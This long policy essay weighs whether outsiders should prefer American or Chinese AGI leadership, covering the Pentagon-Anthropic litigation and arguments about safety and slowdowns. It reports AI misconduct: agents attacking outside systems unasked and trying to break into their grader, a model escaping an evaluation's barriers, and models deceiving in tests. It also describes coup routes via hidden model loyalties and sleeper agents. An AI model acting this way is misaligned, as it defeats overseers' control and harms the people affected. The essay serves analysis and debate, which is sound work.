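America's record with people under its control is mixed. Its conquest of the Philippines, which began in 1899, led to the deaths of some 200,000 civilians, mostly from hunger and disease. After 1945, it occupied Japan and western Germany and helped both become stable democracies. This generosity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Soviet Union was its rival at the time. Still, America eventually gave up control of all three countries, while the CCP has shown no sign of giving up control of Tibet, which it took over in the early 1950s.

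The fourth premise therefore fails as a general claim about democracies, but a narrower version holds. If either the American or the Chinese government were going to dominate everyone, the American one would be less likely to treat its new subjects as the CCP has treated Uyghurs, and more likely to give up its power. That is a reason to prefer American domination to Chinese domination, but not a good reason to want either.

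### Why America in particular

The first premise is about dictators, and the other three are about democracies or open societies in general, so none is about the United States in particular. A victory for Canada or Norway would satisfy them at least as well, and it would worry foreigners less, because neither country has the United States' long record of overthrowing governments.

The usual answer is that Canada cannot win. Anthropic regards China as the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly skilled companies trying to build the most advanced AI. This is a good answer for anyone choosing between likely winners, but it means that the case for America in particular rests mainly on its being the democracy that happens to be ahead.

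Amodei wants a group of countries to win the race. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) proposes a coalition whose members would share chips and the machines that make them, agree on safety rules and help defend each other. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and keep safeguards against it at home. The coalition would begin with democracies, but other countries could join if they met its standards, and Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join.

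An outsider has good reason to prefer this to an American victory alone, provided the other members have real power. They might have some, since the Netherlands and Taiwan could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and chips. But America would still have most of the computing power and all of the leading models. Amodei does not explain who would enforce the rule against repression if the American government broke it.

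The coalition would also treat people differently according to governments that many of them did not choose. Amodei wants the disadvantages of staying outside to be clear. A Vietnamese farmer could not vote to join, and if her government refused to meet the standards, she would suffer some of those disadvantages. Offers to share medicines and other benefits might soften this, but the threat works only if staying outside leaves people worse off. Amodei can reply that the pressure might eventually give her a freer government, as sanctions helped to do in South Africa, but sanctions on Cuba and North Korea have lasted for decades without doing so.

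Robinson objects to the word "entente", which recalls one of the two alliances that went to war in 1914. He fears that dividing the world into armed blocs could turn a local conflict into a world war. Each bloc might also mistake the other's defences for preparations to attack. Amodei does not discuss this risk in the essays that propose the coalition. The risk would fall on people inside and outside both blocs, whichever kind of government they preferred.

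The democratic argument gives an outsider a fairly strong reason to prefer an American victory to a Chinese one if the winner will gain lasting control over everyone else. If America will only be a few months ahead, the reason is weaker, and its strength depends a lot on where the outsider lives. Someone in Taipei might want the longest American lead possible. Someone in Caracas could agree that the CCP is a dictatorship, that elections are valuable and that open societies have better ideas, and still hope that the American military does not get AGI first.

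## Which Americans would win

If an American company built AGI tomorrow, newspapers would report that America had won. The AI would run in the company's data centres, and the company's chief executive might decide what to do with it. The president might order the company to hand it over, or the security agencies might start using it in secret. Congress could pass a law about it, but that would probably take years. The public would have a say only through the politicians it had elected.

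The case for a democratic winner holds only if voters can still remove the Americans who control AGI and courts can still overrule them, because AI could make an American dictatorship as permanent as a Chinese one. Aschenbrenner wants an American lead partly because he fears permanent totalitarian rule, but Rendall and colleagues reply that an American monopoly could also empower dictators inside the United States.

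### Three routes to a coup

Coups are rare in established democracies, partly because plotters need help from many people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could remove that need.

One way to seize power is to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to a single leader. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of the report's scenarios, tension with a rival country leads the military to buy robot soldiers in a hurry. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but never decide which takes priority. The robots will therefore sometimes obey him even when his orders are illegal.

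Another is to give AI systems a hidden loyalty. A chief executive who had replaced his engineers with obedient AI could order it to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, until the armed forces bought robots that passed every test and later turned on the government. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. A loyalty that survived several generations of models would be harder to build, but also hard to detect if the company was far ahead of its inspectors.

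The third is to keep the strongest models for a few people. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of a system as capable as a human expert. A small group with sole use of them could design weapons without employees who might warn the public, or hack the army's existing robots. It could also look for weaknesses in the constitution and plan propaganda. The group might not need to control most of the army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other units from intervening.

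All three require AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, when Forethought published the report. The first two also require governments and armies to rely on AI. Sole access could become dangerous earlier, because it needs little more than a data centre. At present, competition makes it hard for anyone to keep such access for long. But competition can also spread hacking abilities, and *Mythos and AI enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this could let a smaller group disrupt a country at a critical moment. Concentration is probably the greater danger, since a government's defenders could also use any model that had spread.

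For this reason, Forethought advises governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and to avoid a single national AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks. The "Manhattan Project-like program" that a congressional commission recommended in 2024 might help America beat China, but it would put the best AI in one place, where a president or a project director could try to seize it. A larger lead would also make an American coup more dangerous for everyone else, because if the United States could dominate the world, so could whoever seized control of it.

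Amodei similarly worries that drone armies could leave too few "fingers on the button". He also counts AI companies among the threats, which he admits is awkward for the head of one. Companies lack a state's legal authority, but they control the models and could use them to manipulate their customers. He has since compared the danger to the East India Company, a business that came to rule much of India. Amodei concludes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, and that both need checks. This is sensible, but it also suited his company, which was fighting the government in court.

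### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

That fight was over who decides how the military may use AI. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would kill without a person in control.

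In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. For example, Amodei writes in his January 2026 essay that it would probably be constitutional for the government to record every conversation in a public place. In the past, nobody could have listened to them all, but AI could transcribe them and work out which citizens were disloyal.

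On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since they imply that Anthropic is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

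Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even outside defence. Agencies began to comply the same day. The formal designations followed in early March, under two different laws.

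The Pentagon had a serious argument. Hegseth said that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". This should matter to anyone who wants power to stay with people voters can remove, because nobody elected Amodei. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, said that the company's leaders had expected officials to call them in real time if they needed an exception. An officer under attack could hardly wait for a company's approval. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but a vendor the military depends on should not control lawful uses of its technology.

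Anthropic replied that it had never objected to any particular military operation, and it had offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. The dispute was therefore mainly about whether the Pentagon could punish the company for its terms, rather than whether it had to buy Claude.

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers, but found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The law in her case covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system, and she found no good evidence that Anthropic would. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a possible contract and written, "I think we are very close here." The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos. Neither side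 disputed that the company could not change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it.

The federal appeals court in Washington rejected Anthropic's challenge to the other designation, two to one, on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The outcome differed mainly because of the wording of the second law. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that this did not require a bad motive and that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough.

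MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's concern that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. He also rejected the retaliation claim, reasoning that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had passed the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. She thought contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

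Party does not fully explain the rulings. Trump appointed both judges in the majority and Joe Biden appointed Lin, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). But a Republican president also appointed Henderson, who dissented.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, complaining that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case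 Next?*). The court had announced no decision by early December. Until it decides, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the broader bans.

### What the dispute shows

An American company sued its own country's defence ministry during a war and won one of its two cases. Lin first ruled in its favor on 26 March, a month after Trump's order. Former judges, retired military officers and employees of rival AI companies supported the company in court. It is hard to imagine a Chinese company suing the People's Liberation Army and winning, so the case is some evidence that American power faces real checks.

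But the courts were most cautious where the military's needs seemed most urgent. In April, the appeals court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the judges weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against interfering with the supply of AI during an active conflict. Judges might defer even more if they believed America was months from AGI and China was close behind.

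Anthropic's refusal also did little to limit what the military could do. Hegseth said that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon around the time the talks with Anthropic collapsed. A company that keeps its own model out of a surveillance programme cannot stop the programme if a competitor is willing to help.

The appeals court's ruling could make it harder to use one of Forethought's proposed safeguards, which is for developers to train their models to refuse to help with coups. If training a model to refuse tasks can count as manipulating it, a defence secretary could exclude a company for this training too. He could do so without a sinister motive, because a robot that paused to check whether an order was lawful might pause at the wrong moment, and a general might reasonably prefer one that didn't.

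The Pentagon's suspicion of suppliers makes more sense if hidden loyalties are possible. Michael warned that Claude might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery. But a developer could build in a hidden loyalty before delivery. Nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic did so, and the Pentagon never explained why its own tests would miss it. Still, the military has good reason to inspect every supplier's models, including those of companies that praise the president.

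Congress could have settled the original disagreement. A promise to allow all lawful uses protects people only as much as the law does, and Amodei says that the government can still buy Americans' data from private companies and analyse it in bulk. He wants Congress to end this practice and ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. If it did, Hegseth could ask for all lawful uses without getting permission for mass surveillance, and voters could hold someone responsible for the limits. Without such laws, a defence secretary and a few chief executives decide what the limits are.

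### The condition of American checks

The V-Dem Institute, at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, tries to measure how well these checks work by combining the judgements of thousands of experts on elections, courts, legislatures and civil liberties. In its March 2026 report, the institute no longer classified the United States as a liberal democracy, for the first time in more than 50 years. It still classified the country as an electoral democracy, which holds real elections but has weaker limits on its government. America's score for liberal democracy fell by about a quarter in 2025, and Congress's ability to restrain the president declined especially sharply. The ratings of elections changed little.

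Bright Line Watch, a group of American political scientists, found a similar drop when it surveyed others in the field. Their average rating of American democracy fell from 67 out of 100 after the November 2024 election to 55 in February 2025.

In 2024, the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng questioned these numbers, arguing that experts might be giving lower ratings because they had become more pessimistic. They found little sign of a global decline in democracy when they used measures that require less judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections. Researchers at V-Dem replied that these measures miss some of the ways leaders can weaken democracy, and that there was little evidence their experts had become more pessimistic. Conservatives also object that most American professors vote for Democrats and might therefore judge a Republican president harshly.

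These criticisms are a good reason not to take a fall of 12 points too literally. But Little and Meng wrote before Trump's second term and about the whole world, so their findings do not show that American checks are healthy now. Some of the evidence also does not depend on surveys. Trump told every federal agency to cut off a company that had criticised his administration, and the agencies did so without waiting for a court or Congress.

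The United States still has far stronger checks than China, which V-Dem classes as a closed autocracy. But if the president gets control of AGI, the checks on him matter most, and those seem to be the ones that have weakened, which is a problem for the democratic argument. An outsider who remembers the America of 2015 may have an outdated view of them.

### Whether an election would come in time

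The usual reply is that Americans can still vote their leaders out. They did so in 2020, and Trump tried to stay in office after losing. His vice president refused to block the count, state officials refused to change the results, and judges he had appointed rejected his lawsuits. The result stood because enough people refused to help him overturn it. An AI workforce loyal to the president could replace some of those people, though probably not the judges or state officials.

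The timing of elections also limits voters' influence. After the congressional elections of November 2026, Americans have no regular national election until November 2028, and the president's term runs until January 2029. Amodei thinks powerful AI may be only a year or two away, while Congress can take several years to pass a law. If he is right, the politicians already in office will decide who controls AGI before voters get another say. Voters will also have less power over the president than usual, because the Constitution bars Trump from winning a third term. They could only punish his party in 2028.

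However, getting AGI would not let a president abolish elections the next day. The delays Fearon expects with new weapons would also apply to robot soldiers. If building them took five or ten years, the reply would succeed, because Americans would have at least one chance to elect someone else while human soldiers and officials could still refuse illegal orders.

Elections are a weaker check on someone who uses AGI to win them or make them unfair. Even without robots, a president with sole access to the best models could use them to find damaging information about opponents, design propaganda for each voter and look for legal ways to disqualify candidates. Elections also cannot remove the chief executive of an AI company, who might keep control of the strongest model under several presidents.

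So the rules would ideally be in place before AGI arrives. Amodei suggests giving judges or a legal panel an off switch for autonomous weapons, or training the weapons to respond to court orders. Congress could require both without waiting for an election. Forethought argues that even powerful people have reason to support such rules, since they do not know who will be in a position to seize power. A Republican who trusts Trump with a drone army might not trust the next Democratic president with it. But this argument will appeal least to a leader who expects to be in charge.

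### How much risk the democratic argument can bear

The chance of a coup does not by itself make a Chinese victory better. Let q be the chance that an American winner with a decisive strategic advantage ends up as a dictatorship. Let D be the value to outsiders of domination by a democratic America, T the value of domination by an American dictator, and C the value of domination by China. An American victory is better for outsiders if

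(1 − q)D + qT > C

If D is greater than T, this is the same as

q < (D − C) / (D − T)

If, for illustration, D is 100, C is 40 and T is 20, an American victory would be better as long as the chance of dictatorship was below 75%. If an American dictator would be no worse than the Chinese government, an American victory would be better unless dictatorship was certain. An American dictator might be worse, since someone who seized power alone with AI would have no party to restrain him. But a Chinese leader with AGI could also do without his party.

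The answer changes if the alternative is a world that no country dominates. If that world is worth 80, an American victory is better only if the chance of dictatorship is below 25%. A Brazilian could therefore think an American coup fairly likely and still prefer American domination to Chinese domination, while hoping neither country ever gets that much power.

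## Would an American lead make AI safer?

All of these comparisons assume that somebody would control the AI. People who mainly fear an AI takeover, which would harm everyone, can want an American lead without preferring America to China. Their argument has three steps:

1. A large lead gives the leader time, because it can slow down and still be first.
2. The leader spends that time on making its AI safe.
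3. The leader knows how to do this, so the AI it eventually builds is much less likely to take over.

Aschenbrenner (2024) wants America to be able to "cash in" part of its lead in this way. He thinks controlling AI systems much smarter than people is an unsolved but solvable problem, and he fears that things could go badly wrong during a fast intelligence explosion. A country with a rival just behind it would have no time to stop and fix the problems. Anthropic adds that if Chinese developers catch up, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate.

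A Chinese lead would also give the leader time to work on safety. The argument favors America mainly because America is already ahead. Widening its lead would give it more time, while helping China would at first produce a near tie. Anyone who prefers an American lead to an equally long Chinese one must also think that Americans are more likely to use the time for safety, or would use it better.

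Some people may use this argument because it persuades their listeners. In an online discussion, *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win*, one participant recalls people who said they mainly feared either an AI takeover or Chinese values, depending on whom they were talking to. Another attributes perhaps two-fifths of the harm of a Chinese victory to a higher risk of takeover, and the rest to a worse future if no takeover happens.

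### How much time a lead buys

In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to work on alignment. But he also warns, in a passage that Qian quotes, that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them. America is only seven to nine months ahead, so by that reasoning even a one-year delay would currently be too long.

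The calculation is less discouraging if China's speed depends on America's. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to avoid the wind. The developers train on the outputs of American models, buy older training data cheaply, and copy methods that American companies have already paid to test. Suppose this saves them six months. If American companies kept each new model to themselves for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have nothing newer to copy in the meantime, and the gap might hardly change.

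Slowing the research itself would use up more of the lead. America's sixteenfold advantage in computing power is worth about 13 months by itself. That advantage is four doublings, so if each doubling is worth the same, halving American computing power would shorten the lead by about three months. The ChinaTalk article concludes that limits on computing power, or on the use of AI to do AI research, would use up a good part of the lead but probably not all of it.

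Unfortunately, delaying a release sacrifices less than the alternative but also does less to prevent a takeover. The delay protects the public from criminals who would have misused the model. But the company's own staff can go on using the model to build the next one, and a takeover could start inside the company.

Some safety measures cost so little that a developer hardly needs a lead to adopt them. Scott Alexander estimates the cost of the main American proposals in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. Testing a model for its ability to attack infrastructure or help make biological weapons might cost $25 million, while training GPT-6 might cost $25 billion or more. People at AI companies told him that delays and extra staff would bring the total nearer to 1% of training costs, and he allows another 1% for the next round of rules. If safety took 2% of its budget,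 an American developer that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could still train one 9.8 times as large.

Few people, if any, think that measures on this scale would make superintelligence safe. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggests that a developer which spent about 5% more than its commercial interests required would have perhaps a 50% chance of avoiding a takeover. A lead is useful because it gives the developer time to reduce the remaining risk, but nobody has a good estimate of how long that would take.

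How America gets its lead also matters. If it holds China back, for example with tighter chip controls, American developers can slow down and superintelligence will arrive later for everyone. If they pull ahead by building faster and then stop to work on safety, superintelligence may arrive no later than otherwise. Qian notes that people who want a wider gap recommend both approaches. Aschenbrenner could reply that it is better to stop late, when researchers have more capable models to study. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But stopping late means working on models that are closer to being able to take over, and a company that waited too long could not undo its mistake.

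### Whether Americans would slow down

American developers have not slowed down so far, even when China was furthest behind. In 2023, many well-known researchers signed an open letter asking for a six-month halt to training anything more powerful than GPT-4, but the companies carried on. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train a more powerful model unless it could guarantee that its safeguards were adequate.

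The other companies have moved in the same direction. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers the July edition of a safety index from the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 letter. The index's reviewers judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause. The institute wants AI companies to slow down, so it may grade them strictly, but their retreat from these commitments is publicly documented.

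The companies can argue in their defence that the models of 2023 were too weak to justify stopping. They have also begun to hold models back. The limited release of Mythos Preview, for example, gave Anthropic's partners time to fix their software before attackers had anything similar. This used some of the lead for safety, though only by delaying a release.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI attacked outside systems without being asked to, and tried to break into the system that was grading them. Other American developers, including Anthropic, had similar but less serious incidents. Amodei says he wants to slow down because of OpenAI's incident and because AI has begun to speed up AI research. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him within days. Altman, quoted in ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026), said that American competitive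 pressure could not justify recklessness.

It is too early to tell how much this will change. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk thinks research itself is unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new abilities from the public. President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* quotes him saying that America was leading China "and, frankly, I want to keep it that way". The White House has since encouraged companies to let outside evaluators work alongside their staff, which would make a slowdown easier to verify but does not require one.

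Trump's answer points to a weakness in the argument. The people who most want a lead often want it for power or profit, and they see time used for safety work as lost. Qian examines the Chinese strengths that people in Washington cite as reasons America cannot slow down, such as talent, electricity and data, and thinks none of them would matter much during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as America, for instance, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into better models. If people keep finding new reasons to feel threatened, they will never think America's lead is long enough to slow down for safety.

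Even if Washington felt perfectly secure, competition among American companies would be another problem, because America's lead over China doesn't give any one company a lead over the others. If only Anthropic paused for six months to work on safety, OpenAI or Google would probably pass it, and the most dangerous model would come from a company that had not paused. American companies can use the national lead for safety only if they slow down together. Amodei accepts this, and notes that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government help.

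In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he therefore asks for legislation that would include risk assessments, audits, resident outside evaluators and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people setting the pace. He still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic has started working with outside evaluators without waiting for a law, but a speed limit on one company would do little unless its competitors had one too.

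### What the safety tests measure

The usual evidence that Americans would use the time better comes from comparing safety practices. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Anthropic also says that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals, compared with 8% for American models.

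Anthropic competes with these companies, but the second figure comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department. That is a more credible source than a competitor, though hardly a neutral one. The model dates from May 2025, which makes it old by AI standards. Anthropic also mentions an independent assessment from April 2026, in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused dangerous requests about weapons of mass destruction far less often than the best American models, so the gap had probably not closed by this spring.

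There have since been signs of improvement. Concordia AI, a research group with offices in Beijing and Singapore, describes several in its newsletter *AI Safety in China*: a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, limits that Kimi's developer has placed on help with cyberattacks, and a new safety department at ByteDance. Concordia AI also tests leading models, and early in 2026 it found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, its measures of risk had risen severalfold.

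Safeguards matter less for models that anyone can download, because a user with some skill can remove them. Most of the best Chinese models can be downloaded, according to 80,000 Hours. A criminal or terrorist group with a powerful Chinese model might therefore be a serious danger even if the model's developer had trained it carefully. An American company that keeps its model on its own computers can at least watch for such users and cut them off.

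But a jailbreak test measures whether a model will help the wrong person, whereas in a takeover the model would stop obeying anyone. A model might help every criminal who asked and still let its owner switch it off, or refuse them all and have goals of its own. The 94% figure is good evidence that American models were harder to misuse in 2025, but weak evidence about which country's AI is more likely to take over.

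Tests of deception are more relevant, and the results so far do not support the common theory that censorship could make Chinese models better at lying because developers reward them for repeating false accounts of history. In a comparison of several open models, China's GLM-5 deceived least often, 14.5% of the time. The only two American models, both small ones from OpenAI, deceived 47% and 59% of the time. In LieCraft, a game in which players cooperate but some have secret roles, Claude 3.7 was the best deceiver and GPT-4o came second, ahead of every Chinese model tested.

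These results do not show that American AI is more dangerous. The two OpenAI models tested are much weaker than the company's best, and the models in the LieCraft test are old. Skill at a lying game also tends to come with general ability, so the best models may win because they are more capable overall. The tests do show that we can't assume a censored model is deceptive.

The incidents of 2026 are hard to compare too. Most of the known ones involved American models, but American models are more capable, and American companies publish more about what goes wrong. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that in August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got past the barriers around a test conducted by Britain's AI Security Institute. If most Chinese developers publish no safety results, the lack of incident reports from them is not reassuring.

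State-backed testers in China do look for problems. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, tested 15 models from three companies in July 2025. It found high risks but mostly did not disclose which model had which problem. A regulator with the full results could still act on them, but a hospital could not use the published results to choose between two models, and a foreign researcher could not check the findings.

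### Who would do the research

America's biggest advantage may be its people. Much alignment work happens at American companies and small nonprofits nearby, and people move between the two. American companies are also larger. Qian reports that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, so it had far fewer people to spare for work that did not directly improve its products.

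China also has a community of AI safety researchers, though it is younger and smaller than America's. Concordia AI collected papers by Chinese researchers on the safety of advanced models from April 2023 to May 2024, and counted about 15 a month and 11 key research groups. It found relatively little work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Since then, Chinese researchers have published on both interpretability and the security of AI agents, and have measured how readily agents copy themselves to other computers. In 2025, leading Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to Britain's and America's safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest, 2025) describes this as a pivotal moment but expects the association to face substantial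 difficulties at home.

The companies seem less interested than the academics. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around China's main AI conference, concludes that the leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of complying with the rules. Several interviewees said American chip controls had left developers with too little computing power for testing, though they have an obvious motive to blame the controls. On Alexander's figures, basic testing costs a thousandth as much as training a top American model. The share would be larger for Chinese developers, who train cheaper models, but probably still too small to explain why ten of 13 published nothing.

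If the complaint is even partly right, however, chip controls give American companies more time to work on safety but leave Chinese companies with fewer resources for it. This would be a worthwhile trade-off if the first superintelligence were certain to be American and could prevent dangerous Chinese ones. But if China reached the same level six months later with a model it had barely tested, the controls would only have delayed the danger a little.

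Safety research also spreads more easily than chips do. If an American laboratory published a method for aligning a superintelligence, Chinese developers could use it too, and they would have good reason to, since an AI takeover would ruin them as well. An outsider should therefore care a lot about whether the leader shares what it learns. A company might keep the method secret for commercial reasons, or a government might classify it because it also made the AI more useful.

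### What China asks of its developers

Chinese officials have been writing about losing control of AI for longer than many Americans realise. A September 2024 framework, written under the guidance of China's internet regulator, acknowledged that future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added that this might follow a sudden leap in AI's intelligence. An expert commentary on the regulator's website explained that the aim was to guard against threats to human survival.

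TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, goes further. Its preface warns that AI has started to improve itself, and that the speed and direction of progress might exceed what people can foresee or control. Amodei raised a similar worry the same month. But the framework's principles also make promoting AI innovation the first priority.

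None of these frameworks is binding on developers. Carnegie Endowment (2025) makes this point about the 2025 version but expects it to influence technical standards and perhaps later regulations. Much other Chinese policy is similar. For example, China's revised Cybersecurity Law mentions AI safety but adds no new legal requirements, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

China's government has been firmer about AI agents, which can carry out long tasks by themselves. A May 2026 policy names "operational loss of control" as a risk and tells developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from bad behavior by agents. China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, according to a longer version of the same Reuters report in Hong Kong's The Standard. The head of Concordia AI believes it would be the world's first such standard. China relies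 on official standards and outside tests, and has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies.

Chinese officials do not appear to treat catastrophic AI risks as a top priority. Asia Society found that regulators still concentrate on whether AI produces politically forbidden content, and pay less attention to catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a government think tank accepted that loss of control was a risk but gave it medium to low priority. The think tank's view may be changing, since in February 2026 it widened its safety benchmark to cover the dangers of the most advanced models.

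American rules are also modest. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety policy and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who reveal violations. It does not require anyone to stop training a dangerous model. The protection for employees may be the most important difference from China, because a government cannot act on dangers it does not know about.

### Whether the Party would stop a dangerous AI sooner

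In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's leaders, suggested that the Chinese Communist Party would see an AI it could not control as a threat to its rule, and might stop it sooner than an American government would. The Party could place officials in ministries and companies to watch for signs of trouble. If Shih is right, someone who thinks the Party cares only about power has more reason to trust it on this danger.

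The Chinese government has shown that it can stop a profitable industry. In 2021, it banned companies from making a profit by tutoring children in school subjects, and most of a huge industry disappeared within months. An American president who wanted to halt training at Google would face lawsuits, lobbyists and a Congress worried about the stock market. China also accepts somewhat slower AI progress for the sake of other goals. It has turned away American chips that Washington was willing to sell, so that its own chipmakers would have customers, and has publicised court rulings that protect workers from replacement by AI. Neither of these choices had anything to do with preventing a takeover, however.

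Hanania challenges this view in *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?* by asking why the Chinese state, which readily suppresses things it considers harmful, including smoking and cleavage in video games, is not already slowing AI research. Perhaps its leaders do not believe superintelligence is near. They may also think they can control it. Chinese policymakers have generally treated AI as a powerful technology that they can manage through standards and supervision. Shih's mechanism would begin to work only when they changed their minds, and by then an AI might have learned to hide what it was doing.

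The Party might also be slow to act because AI could help it find disloyal officials. An insecure leader would find it hard to give up an AI that did this better than any human inspector. If the AI had its own reasons for wanting power, it would have an incentive to seem perfectly loyal. Shih's argument is therefore weaker for an AI that looks like an excellent servant than for one that looks like a rival.

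The main objection is that the leaders might not hear about the danger. Officials often keep bad news to themselves when their superiors punish people for reporting it. By 1983, three years before the Chernobyl explosion, Soviet nuclear officials knew that Chernobyl's type of reactor had a dangerous flaw, but they did not properly warn the operators. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had told colleagues about a new illness. An engineer at a Chinese AI company who noticed something alarming could report it privately to the authorities, but might go to prison for telling the public. If the official who received the report had promised Beijing a successful model by the end of the year, that official might not pass it on.

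American employees can warn the public without going through their bosses. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over fears that AI might kill everyone, and explained why on national television. Soon afterwards, Amodei published his essay and the president refused to slow down, which suggests that Americans may hear about a danger early and still not act.

Shih and his critics are talking about different parts of the same probability:

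P(stops in time) = P(leaders learn of the danger) × P(they act, once they know)

Suppose American leaders had an 80% chance of learning about a dangerous AI in time and a 30% chance of then acting, while Chinese leaders had a 40% chance of learning and a 60% chance of then acting. Each country would have a 24% chance of stopping it. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good ones, but they show why we can't tell which country is more likely to stop a dangerous AI just from the fact that China censors its press or that Washington listens to lobbyists.

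They also suggest that China would gain most from letting engineers report problems safely, and that America would gain most from deciding in advance what evidence would make it stop a training run.

### How far safety favors either country

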